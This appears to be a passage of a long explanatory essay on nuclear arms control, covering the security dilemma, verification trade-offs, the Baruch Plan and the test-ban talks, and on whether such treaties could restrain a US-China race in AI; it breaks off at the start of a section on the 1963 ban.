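# Nuclear arms control between great powers, and whether agreements like it could contain an AI arms race

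## Why rivals agree to limit weapons, and what is meant by an AI arms race

Nuclear arms control is the attempt by rival states to limit nuclear weapons, or their use, by agreement. It began in 1946, when the United States proposed placing atomic energy under international control and the Soviet Union rejected the terms. From the 1960s, the two powers signed treaties that banned nuclear tests in the open air and first capped, then cut, the number of long-range missiles on each side. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian strategic forces (long-range nuclear weapons that can strike the other country's homeland), expired in February 2026.

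The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and to put AI to military use, and many proposals for restraining that competition borrow from nuclear treaties. Whether this approach would work depends on what an agreement would limit, why each side would want the limit, how each could check that the other was keeping it, and what would make the agreement hold or fail.

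### The aims of arms control

Arms control differs from disarmament, which means reducing or abolishing weapons. An arms control treaty may freeze an arsenal at its present size, or forbid one way of basing missiles, and leave the number of warheads unchanged. The thinking behind such treaties dates from about 1960. *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, gave arms control three aims: to avoid a war that neither side wants, to make a war less violent if it comes anyway, and to hold down the costs and risks of preparing for one. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, an American research institute, calls these aims canonical.

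Fewer weapons do not automatically serve any of these aims. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in *Daedalus* in 1960, complained that people talked about arms as though they could only go up or down. Enemies might do better to negotiate for more arms, or for different ones, if the result left neither side tempted to strike first. They might also exchange facilities, such as radar posts on each other's soil, to give both sides more warning of an attack. Schelling pointed out that such measures could cost more than they saved, so making the balance safer and making it cheaper may require different treaties.

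The list had critics within the field, including Bernard Brodie, one of the first nuclear strategists. In 1976 he argued that war between the superpowers was extremely unlikely and that arms control could do little to change the odds. He thought only very small arsenals would limit the destruction if war came. He had most sympathy for the aim of saving money.

John Maurer argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) that states have sought disarmament, stability and advantage over rivals through arms control, and that the successful agreements served several of these purposes at once. Talks are therefore weak evidence of friendship, since one party may be negotiating to limit the weapons in which the other is ahead.

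### The security dilemma and mutual vulnerability

Two states can arm against each other even when both are content with the status quo. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, traced this to the lack of any authority above states that could enforce their promises. Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make its rival less safe. The rival responds in kind, and both end up with more weapons and no more security. Jervis's example is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but whatever Britain intended, a fleet of that size could also raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and cut off their colonies.

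Jervis analysed the problem partly as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles of this kind in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which pursued game theory because of its possible use in nuclear strategy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two players each choose whether to hold back (cooperate) or arm (defect). A player does best by arming while the other holds back, next best if both hold back, worse if both arm, and worst by holding back alone. If they play only once, each has reason to arm whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if both had held back.

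Jervis argues that fear of being the only one to hold back drives the security dilemma most strongly. A state that can survive being cheated can wait for clear evidence before it reacts, but one that a single surprise could ruin has to act at the first ambiguous sign. The American debate over the hydrogen bomb was about how vulnerable the United States was in this sense. Opponents of a crash programme believed the country had enough of a margin to live with a Soviet lead, while supporters held that if the Soviets got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

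The weapons themselves can also ease or worsen the security dilemma. Jervis identified two properties that matter: whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether observers can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Combining these gives four possible situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states must behave like aggressors | The dilemma remains, but both sides can be reasonably safe |
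| **An observer can tell them apart** | No dilemma, though aggression is possible and preparations for it give warning | Doubly stable |

Jervis argued that the effect of nuclear weapons resembles a world in which defence dominates, even though no defence can stop a large nuclear attack. This depends on each side having a second-strike capability, meaning forces that would survive a surprise attack and could still destroy the attacker. Both sides can have one at the same time. It is fairly cheap (Jervis put the cost of deterring a direct attack on the United States at under one per cent of national product), and it does not require either side to match every weapon the other builds. Missiles on submarines suited this purpose best, because they were hard to find and, at the time, probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets. By contrast, accurate land-based missiles with several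 warheads each could destroy the other side's missiles in their silos, which gave an advantage to whoever fired first.

The superpower treaties rested on a shared interest in reducing each side's ability to strike first. If striking first brings an advantage, each government must worry that the other will attack out of fear of being attacked. Schelling called this "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack", and it can start a war between two states that both prefer peace. Both therefore gain by giving up some ability to strike first, provided the other does so too. Strategic stability is the resulting balance, in which neither side profits from attacking first or from racing to build more weapons. It requires each side's population to remain exposed to the other's weapons, because a state that could shield its cities would have less to fear from starting a war. Schelling compared the standoff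 to an exchange of hostages and insisted that it needed no trust or good faith. He thought agreement might even come more easily between governments that openly admitted their distrust.

Jervis later weighed objections to this theory in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*. Some strategists complained that it did too little for allies, because an American threat to start a nuclear war over an attack on Western Europe is hard to believe if neither homeland can escape destruction. Jervis replied that nobody can be sure of keeping a small war small, so the risk of escalation deters even when the deliberate threat does not. A harder objection to answer is that some wars begin with an aggressor rather than mutual fear. Reassurance aimed at a frightened state may encourage an ambitious one, as British policy towards Hitler did. Jervis also conceded that arms control made its greatest progress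 while Mikhail Gorbachev was liberalising the Soviet Union, and suspected that political change inside one of the rivals had achieved more than the theorists' ideas.

The historical record offers some encouragement to anyone hoping for agreements between governments that have not changed. An analysis in War on the Rocks, an online journal of defence policy, looks beyond the US-Russian relationship and concludes that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calm ones. Governments today may not be alarmed enough to negotiate, however. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that the longer several states hold nuclear weapons without using them, the harder it becomes to generate the concern that moved Cold War negotiators. CISSM's *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), from a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, describes how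 policy makers turned their attention after the Cold War from avoiding nuclear war to terrorism, civil violence and the spread of weapons to new states.

### An arms race as a repeated game

Real rivals face the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, so a state tempted to cheat this year has to consider what the other will do once it finds out. Schelling made this point in 1960, when both superpowers had stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing an agreement. He wrote that the main sanction behind any such arrangement is the expectation that each side will abstain only if the other does.

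A simple model describes a state's choice between keeping an arms agreement and cheating on it. In each period, the state receives R if both sides show restraint, P if both race, and T if it cheats while the other side still believes in the agreement, where T > R > P. The state values a payoff one period away at a fraction d of the same payoff today. The other side needs k periods to detect cheating, after which both race forever.

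Permanent restraint is then worth R/(1 − d). A cheater collects T for k periods and P ever after, which is worth T(1 − d^k)/(1 − d) + P·d^k/(1 − d). Restraint pays at least as well if R ≥ T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k, and a little rearranging gives the condition

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

If T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. Since 0.9 to the sixth power is about 0.53 and to the seventh about 0.48, the agreement holds if the other side detects cheating within six periods and fails if detection takes seven. Restraint is worth 30, while cheating is worth about 28.7 if it stays hidden for six periods and about 30.9 for seven. Cheating detected after one period is worth only 14.

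The deadline for detecting cheating depends on the other numbers. If the prize for cheating doubles to T = 10, detection has to come within two periods. If T is 5 again but governments care less about the future, so that d is 0.8, it has to come within three. A treaty can therefore survive fairly poor monitoring if the weapon it limits is slow-moving and modestly useful, but it needs very good monitoring if the weapon is fast and valuable.

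The model's most serious omission is a gain so large that the victim cannot respond. The threat of permanent racing deters cheating only if the victim can still race when it finds out. Suppose a cheater who stays hidden long enough wins outright and collects 5 in every later period as well. Cheating is then worth 50 and restraint 30, and because T exceeds R in every period, no amount of patience makes restraint the better choice. The victim would have to detect cheating early enough to have time to respond before the lead became decisive. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calls this time the response window and models how it shrinks during a pause in AI development.

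The model also leaves out how much the victim loses while the cheating lasts. That loss does not affect the cheater's decision, but it matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to sign, as the hydrogen bomb dispute showed. In the model, a false alarm would also set off a permanent race between two states that had both kept their word. Even without errors, restraint is only one possible outcome, because a state that expects its rival to race has good reason to race too. The two sides must also settle the terms first, and a government that expects a deal to last for decades has more reason to hold out for a better one, so the patience that helps to enforce an agreement can also delay it.

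### Why inspection can stand in the way

The model takes the detection delay k as given, but in practice states can shorten it through verification, which means checking that the other party is keeping an agreement. A state can use its own satellites, sensors and other remote methods, which diplomats call national technical means. It can also ask for on-site inspections by foreign or international inspectors inside the other country. In principle, inspectors could go anywhere at any time and detect violations almost immediately, so one might expect rivals to sign such agreements often.

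Rivals seldom agree to limit weapons, even though arming is expensive. The world spent about 2.7 trillion dollars on its armed forces in 2016, and much of that went to offsetting rivals' efforts. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that agreements are rare because the inspections needed to verify them can also reveal other military secrets. A visit to confirm that a base holds no forbidden missiles may also show how to attack the base, or what other weapons are there. They find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in.

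A deal therefore requires inspections that reveal enough to catch a cheater with high probability, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. In the model, the first requirement sets a minimum level of openness and the second sets a maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, no arrangement will satisfy both states, even though both would gain from a deal. The gap tends to be largest when the banned item is small, quick to make or similar to something civilian, and when it sits close to other secrets. For instance, inspectors could check a ban on producing material for nuclear bombs by visiting a few large plants, but to check a ban on turning that material into weapons they might have to search any number of military bases.

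Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, although it hoped to revive them, and it still obstructed inspectors. The office that hid the programmes also handled Saddam's personal safety, and inspectors needed to search the presidential palaces where he lived. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Recordings of Saddam's meetings show officials discussing the danger that inspections posed to the regime. American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

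The years between the world wars offer a cleaner comparison, because the same governments agreed to limit large warships but not air or land forces. The naval treaties of Washington and London provided for no inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could count the hulls. Limits on aircraft and armies would have required inspectors, because factories could switch from civil to military planes and conscription turned civilians into soldiers. The British Admiralty did not want foreign inspectors to discover that some of its stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level". If France had learned how weak Britain was, it might have stopped believing the British promise to defend it.

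Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern in the Cold War, when most agreements covered weapons that each side could count from outside. The arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off arose at some point in these races, but it did not necessarily cause all of that spending. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics, especially on hawks who reject any treaty they consider weakly verified. Coe and Vaynman answer that hawks can make this argument only because stronger inspection would be too dangerous to accept. That is plausible, but it does not show that stronger inspection would satisfy every hawk.

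One of their results addresses the case where the simple game fails because cheating brings a decisive gain. They argue that if inspection carried no military risk, two states could always reach a deal, even if one could arm quickly and decisively and the other could respond only slowly. Perfect monitoring would reveal the cheating at once, and the slower state would be no worse off than without an agreement. However, a state that had stopped its own programme to honour the deal, and needed months to restart it, might well be worse off, and the argument would then fail.

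They suggest three ways to ease the trade-off. A neutral inspectorate could report only whether a state was complying, but both sides would have to trust it to keep everything else secret, and that trust would be hard to establish after Iraq. Better sensors could make visits unnecessary. Open societies have less to lose from inspection than closed ones because rivals already know a good deal about them.

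### Three different things called an AI arms race

People use the phrase "AI arms race" for at least three kinds of competition, and an agreement to limit one would do little to limit the others.

"AI arms race" sometimes refers to AI in nuclear command, meaning software that sifts warning data, suggests options to commanders or helps to pass on their orders. The main danger is a war started by mistake, which is a risk even without AI. The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, warns that a Chinese early-warning system, built so that China could launch its missiles before an attack destroyed them, might mistake an American missile test for an attack. Adding AI could help such a system read the data faster, but perhaps also make the same mistake faster. A limit would be a rule of conduct, such as requiring that humans make the decision to launch. Schelling counted avoiding false alarms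 among the interests that enemies share, so both sides have a motive to agree on such a rule whether or not they are racing.

Competition over AI in other weapons comes closest to an arms race in the ordinary sense. Armed forces want drones that can find and attack targets without a human operator, and faster ways of choosing what to strike. Each has reason to fear that a rival will get them first. Inspectors could in principle count the drones, but checking from outside what the software in them may do is much harder.

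In its broadest sense, "AI arms race" refers to the competition over frontier AI, the most capable general models at any given time. Hatz (2025) reports in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that many scholars reject this label, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy, like electricity, rather than a particular weapon system. They prefer "technology race", or look to other precedents such as the space race, in which prestige mattered a great deal. They accept that a technology race can include an arms race in its military applications.

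Two states that agree to stop improving general AI give up medicines, software and economic growth along with any military advantage, so mutual restraint is worth less to each of them than in a missile ban, where they give up only the missile. Coe and Vaynman mention in passing that the powers between the world wars could have banned all mechanised vehicles, civilian as well as military, so that nobody would have had to tell a tractor factory from a tank factory. The ban would have been easy to check but ruinously expensive. States trying to limit frontier AI face a similar choice between a broad ban that is easy to check and a narrower one that sacrifices less but is harder to check. This is part of the wider problem of dual-use technology, meaning technology with both civilian and military uses, which Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine in *Dual Use Deception*.

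The term "arms race" does reflect a belief about AI that "technology race" can miss. Some people expect the competition to end in superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, and expect whoever builds it first to gain a lead that rivals cannot overcome. Supporters of the hydrogen bomb reasoned the same way. If these people are right, AI's civilian uses will do little to calm the rivalry, because each side will be most afraid of coming second.

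### What researchers have taken from the nuclear comparison

A review by Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, is the broadest survey of how scholars have used nuclear history to think about AI. Hatz searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work, then checked the reference lists of the results. The review includes only studies that are mainly about the risks or governance of AI and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. Hatz found 43 such works and sorted them into four areas: the early years of a new technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

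Critics of the nuclear comparison can point to several differences. AI is software, and easier to hide than a uranium plant. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments led work on the bomb from early on. AI is also progressing faster, and no event has produced a consensus about its danger as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. The papers in the review mostly accept these differences. Many discuss an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear plants, and most of those also explain why an exact copy would not work. Several focus instead on the chips used to train AI, which are physical objects and come from a small number of suppliers.

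Comparing AI with nuclear weapons can be useful even if the two are not closely alike. Hatz identifies three uses. First, nuclear strategy supplies concepts, such as deterrence and stability, for describing a rivalry precisely. A study by Stafford and colleagues, for example, combines the security dilemma with the economics of patent races, and finds that spending on safety can raise the overall risk if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner. Second, nuclear history provides warnings about what is likely to fail. Third, governments once seriously discussed handing atomic energy to an international body, which makes equally radical proposals for AI easier to put forward.

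This finding describes how scholars argue, and does not test whether a policy borrowed from nuclear treaties would restrain anyone. The method also favours a favourable verdict on the nuclear analogy, because the review included only works that engaged with a nuclear case and made recommendations for AI. Hatz left out studies that argue for extending existing law to AI-enabled weapons or to AI in military decisions, so the review is more useful for frontier AI than for nuclear command or the battlefield. Its most concrete lessons are warnings, and their value depends on whether the history behind them is accurate. Several of the reviewed works base their warnings on the American plan of 1946, which they treat as a caution against any proposal that would lock in one country's lead.

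## The Baruch Plan of 1946: international control of atomic energy

In June 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, proposed handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body. American officials knew that their monopoly could not last, because scientists everywhere understood the basic physics, and they saw no defence against the bomb. Once other countries had it, the United States would face a risk of surprise attack. The Soviet Union wanted to be rid of the American bomb. Both governments had agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, whose twelve members were to work out the terms.

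### Owning the dangerous work instead of inspecting it

Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired the committee that prepared the American position. It relied on five consultants led by David Lilienthal, head of a federal power agency. The most influential was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal Report in about seven weeks. They first looked for a way to make inspection work, but unanimously concluded that inspection alone could not control atomic energy.

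According to *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), control was difficult because making fuel for power stations and making explosive for bombs follow nearly the same process most of the way. If countries could run their own uranium plants and merely promised not to build bombs, inspectors would have to judge the purpose of lawful work. The report cited an estimate that a single plant of one type would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters. Few able scientists would want a job looking for bad faith. Those who took it would fall behind technically, and they could not search for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Mutual suspicion would also give each country a reason to start secret work.

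The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous work itself. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, enrich uranium, operate the reactors that made plutonium, and carry out all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do other research, make medical isotopes and run certain power reactors under licence. The consultants expected that about half of any large atomic power industry would have to belong to the Authority.

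This arrangement would have made the inspectors' job much easier, because any uranium mine or enrichment plant outside the Authority would have been illegal, whatever its purpose. In arms control terms, it would have improved distinguishability, which is how easily an inspector can tell a permitted activity from a forbidden one. The arrangement also depended on uranium being the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction, which meant that controlling uranium was enough to control the whole field.

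The Authority could not defend its plants against the countries they stood in. The consultants therefore wanted to spread plants and stockpiles around the world, so that if one country seized those on its soil, others could take over the ones on theirs. Such a seizure would be a breakout, meaning that a country leaves or secretly breaks a limit to gain a lead before others can respond. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan, later estimated that a country could make a bomb within twelve months of seizing a plant, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, so other countries would have a year at most to respond.

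The report had weak points. The licensed power reactors were to run on "denatured" fuel, which contained another isotope meant to make it useless in a bomb. Other scientists and General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, attacked this idea as soon as the report came out. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the idea has not held up. The report also did not say whether the existing American bombs would be destroyed or go to the United Nations, and it left the order of most steps to negotiation.

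### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's answer

President Truman chose Baruch, a financier, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch kept the Authority but gave private industry a larger part in mining and refining. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), emphasized punishment far more than the consultants had. The UN Charter let any of the five permanent members of the Security Council veto action against a violator, but Baruch insisted that the veto not apply to atomic violations.

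Baruch also said that the United States would stop making bombs, and dispose of those it had, only once a system of control was working and the penalties were in place. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, the government's wartime head of science, had already suggested leaving the bombs until last, and Acheson's committee had stressed that the report did not oblige the United States to stop production at the outset. Under Baruch's plan, however, one of the first steps would be a survey of uranium supplies, including those in the Soviet Union.

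Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet answer five days later. He proposed a treaty that would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require countries to destroy all existing bombs within three months. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain. A committee would then study how to ensure compliance. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, quotes one scholar's view that the Soviet Union kept its ideas about control deliberately vague. In July, Gromyko told the commission that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection (N.Z. Press Association, *Atomic Energy Control*).

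Much of the argument that followed was about the veto, which was probably the least important issue. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Baruch could no longer compromise on the veto because he had told Americans so often that the issue was vital.

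### Who gives up what first

The harder problem was the order of the steps. The United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union was still building one, so any order left one of them exposed before the other.

| Step | The United States gives up | The Soviet Union gives up | If the deal collapses at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| **American order** | | | |
| 1. Talks and treaty | Some theoretical knowledge | Nothing yet | The Soviet bomb may come up to a year sooner, but the United States is still making bombs |
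| 2. Uranium survey | Most of its other scientific knowledge | Secrecy about its uranium and perhaps its plants | The United States has bombs and a better idea of what to aim them at |
| 3. Transfer of plants | Ownership of plants that remain on American soil | The right to build its own | The United States can take its plants back |
| 4. Disposal of bombs | Its bombs | Nothing more | Each side can seize the Authority's plants on its own soil |
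| **Soviet order** | | | |
| 1. Ban and destruction | Its bombs | A promise not to build any | The United States must rebuild, without knowing how far the Soviet Union has got |
| 2. Control | Access, on terms not yet settled | Access, on terms not yet settled | Depends on the terms |

Both orders look worse when one reasons backwards from the last step. By step 4 of the American plan, the Soviet Union would have nothing left to offer, and the United States, still the only country with bombs, could always judge the controls not quite adequate. A Soviet planner who foresaw this would refuse the survey at step 2. Zaidi and Dafoe call the arrangement a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could stop partway through and lose little. Under Gromyko's order, the Soviet Union would have had little reason to let anyone search its territory once the American bombs were gone.

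Wallace explained the Soviet position to Truman by comparing the talks to a card game. The Soviet Union held two cards, American ignorance of its technical progress and of its uranium, and the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Barnard and colleagues had reassured American readers that the United States would be in "a favorable position" if the plan broke down at any time during the transition. That advantage worried the Soviet Union. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the Americans should be able to keep making bombs through most of the process.

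One remedy is to divide the concessions into small pieces and exchange them in turn, so that neither side risks much at once. That works badly for information, since nobody can take back what a survey reveals. Another is to let the steps overlap, as in a State Department plan of December 1945 that would have allowed a new stage to begin before the previous one was complete. Secretary of State James Byrnes also left key passages about stages out of the proposal he took to Moscow that month, but Truman objected and Byrnes had to restore them.

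### The vote and the Soviet bomb

The Soviet position softened a little that autumn. In October, according to the historian David Holloway in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a scientific adviser wrote to two senior Soviet leaders that their country seemed to oppose verification altogether. Cables from Stalin's papers show that on 9 November he approved a proposal for permanent international control with its own inspection bodies, inside the Security Council system. Gromyko later accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote.

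On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, and Gromyko was still asking for an early ban, so *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) was too hopeful in calling the vote a triumph for the United States and the veto over punishments the only major disagreement. The Council sent the matter back to the commission in March 1947, the Soviet Union vetoed the commission's reports in 1948, and the talks stopped in November 1949.

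The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Groves had usually said that this would take twenty years. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, there were fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947, more than 100 in 1949, and over 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

### Why the plan failed

Some writers blame the plan's failure on the American terms. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because Soviet leaders saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance. The order of the plan's steps supports this conclusion, as does the make-up of the United Nations, where the United States and its allies had most of the votes. A Soviet adviser predicted that any international control body would probably be American in practice.

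The Soviet evidence makes it doubtful that fairer terms would have worked. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. In Holloway's reading, the Soviet concessions of late 1946 do not show that Stalin thought an agreement possible or even desirable, since it made sense for him to offer a coherent alternative while denying the United States any political benefit from its monopoly. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. But he added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his either. Stalin's resolve may therefore have rested partly on his judgement of the American offer, and nobody can say how he would have responded to one he believed.

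Secrecy made agreement harder on both sides. Groves's confidence in a long monopoly depended partly on a secret American effort to buy up the world's uranium. He would not discuss it, so other officials could not check his reasoning. Anyone who expected twenty years of monopoly had little reason to trade it away. The public believed in a single "atomic secret", and Wu reports that polls found less support for international control when the question mentioned bomb secrets. The discovery of a Soviet spy ring in Canada in early 1946 made matters worse. For the Soviet Union, inspection could reveal targets for a preventive attack and threaten the regime's hold on a closed society, an extreme form of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

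American domestic politics explains the terms of the offer better than it explains the outcome. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, and the experts who had written it declined to work under him, partly so that they would be free to criticise him. Many atomic scientists, the natural supporters of international control, spent much of 1946 fighting military control of atomic energy at home.

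Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan had more than enough reasons to fail, and that better policymaking would probably not have saved it. This seems right, because either Stalin's atomic programme or the American refusal to give up the bomb first would probably have been enough on its own. American troops were going home at the time, and Washington saw the Soviet army as a threat to Europe, as the US Department of Energy's history in OSTI's *international control* notes. The episode is weak evidence against international ownership as a design, because nobody tried it. It is better evidence that a country that is ahead will find it hard to make an offer that a country behind will believe.

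### An international monopoly on dangerous AI

Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) explicitly revive the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control. According to Hatz, they accept that it would require states to give up a great deal of sovereignty and has no modern precedent, but argue that emerging technologies may need institutions on that scale. Other proposals take CERN, the European physics laboratory, as a model for shared AI research. A shared laboratory could end a race only if it were the only place allowed to do the most dangerous work, because its members could otherwise still run their own programmes.

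An AI version of the Authority might own the largest data centres and train the most capable models, leaving smaller systems to companies and governments. Compute, meaning the chips used to train and run AI and the calculations done on them, would take the place of uranium. Any very large training run outside the Authority would be illegal, whatever its purpose. Proposals to cap training rather than internationalise it rely on a similar size threshold.

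Two parts of the 1946 design would work badly for AI. If a country seized a uranium plant, other countries would see it and have time to respond, but a trained model is a file that a spy or host government could copy without anyone noticing. The plan also required the Authority to lead the world in atomic research so that it could recognise cheating, and an AI authority would have to build very advanced systems for the same reason. Zaidi and Dafoe expect accidents to be harder to manage with AI than with nuclear weapons, so the AI authority's own work could be dangerous, but if it had a monopoly, it could work slowly.

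In one respect, an American offer to share control of AI with China would be more credible today than the 1946 offer to the Soviet Union was. Zaidi and Dafoe list a rough balance of power as one of the few changes that might have saved the 1946 talks, because it would have allowed an even exchange. The United States and China both train advanced models now, so they could open comparable sites to each other at the same time.

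In other respects the offer would be harder to believe than in 1946. Inspectors can watch a bomb being dismantled, but they cannot be sure that a deleted model has no hidden copy, so the last step would be even less certain. Nuclear weapons add little once a country can survive an attack and strike back, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI capability stops being useful. The leader's temptation to delay would therefore keep growing. Private companies lead AI development, so the American government would also first have to take control of something it does not own. The United States would probably have to make a risky concession early to overcome the suspicion that it wanted to lock in its lead. It could, for example, place some of its largest data centres under joint management before asking to survey China's, but American leaders were unwilling to take a comparable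 risk in 1946.

Supporters of radical plans can reply that a crisis changes what politicians will accept. Zaidi and Dafoe find that proposals that normally look naive became official policy after Hiroshima, when a terrible war had just ended and governments were already building new international institutions. Even Groves, who doubted that international control could work, signed the letter that recommended the Acheson-Lilienthal Report as a framework. But the opportunity lasted less than a year after Hiroshima. By mid-1946, the Truman administration had given up whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda.

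Hiroshima made Washington willing to consider international control, but it also led Stalin to speed up his bomb programme. An event that showed how much power AI could give one country might well lead its rivals to speed up their own AI programmes. An accident that frightened the country responsible as much as everyone else would give both sides a better reason to negotiate, but there is no example of one from the early nuclear years.

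*Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, takes the plan's failure as a sign of how strongly countries resist giving up sovereignty, even when doing so would benefit everyone. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), a blog post about superintelligence, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. Governments chose partial enforcement for nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear plants but does not own them.

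## The 1963 test ban, SALT and the ABM Treaty: limits checked from a distance

Inspections of civilian plants could not limit the weapons the superpowers already had. The first agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit these weapons did not use inspectors and restricted only what each side could observe from a distance. They covered nuclear tests in 1963, and missiles and missile defences in 1972. Most activity that neither side could observe stayed legal, and both put much of their effort into it.

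### The quarrel over inspections

Fallout made nuclear testing a public issue. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded at Bikini atoll with a force of about 15 million tons of TNT, nearly double the prediction, and its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Governments had strategic motives for a ban too. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents, shows that President Kennedy hoped a ban would hold back China's bomb programme, while Soviet leaders worried about West Germany. American scientists advised that a halt would preserve their country's lead in warhead design. The two superpowers and Britain stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated.

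Distant stations can detect a nuclear test in the open air by its sound, radio signals and radioactive debris. A deeply buried explosion gives off only seismic waves, as an earthquake does. In principle, the ground's first movement distinguishes the two. An explosion pushes out in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every distant station. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so the ground first moves up at some stations and down at others. But when the event is small, background noise hides that first movement, and an earthquake can look like a bomb.

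In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides met in Geneva and recommended a network of about 170 monitoring posts. They expected it to identify 90 per cent of events as strong as a five-kiloton explosion, and inspectors might have to visit the rest. Soviet estimates put the number of unidentified events at about 20 a year, and American estimates put it at about 100. The experts had very little evidence to work from, because only one underground nuclear test had taken place before the meeting, according to Richards and Zavales (1996) in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*.

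American scientists soon became much more pessimistic. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that between 100 and 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, seismologists knew that the true number was about zero. Albert Latter of RAND calculated that setting off a bomb inside a large enough cavity, known as decoupling, might make its signal 300 times weaker. Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to evade it.

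The central dispute was over how many suspicious events inspectors could visit on Soviet soil each year. Time's *Test Ban Chronology* records the main positions, as do Richards and Zavales.

| Date | American demand | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 20 | None |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Drops the demand and leaves underground tests out | None |

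A misunderstanding in late 1962 made matters worse. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered two to four inspections. Dean, who had spoken to a Soviet minister without an interpreter, insisted he had offered eight to ten, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

The importance of the difference between three visits and seven depended on how many seismic events looked suspicious. Suppose that four secret tests are hidden among 12 suspicious events in a year, that inspectors choose events at random, and that a visit always exposes a test. Three visits would have about a 75 per cent chance of catching at least one test, and seven visits a 99 per cent chance. Either might deter a cautious government. But with 300 suspicious events, as Romney's figures allowed, the chance would be only 4 per cent with three visits and 24 per cent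 with 20. By 1962 better data had lowered the American estimate for larger events to 10 or 15 a year, and the United States reduced the number of visits it demanded.

Some American officials had never expected to be certain of catching cheating. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's second Secretary of State, would have settled for an "imperfect" system that made cheating risky, but conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted an ironclad one. Khrushchev objected to having inspectors in the Soviet Union at all. He wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe.

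### A ban on the tests that everyone could see

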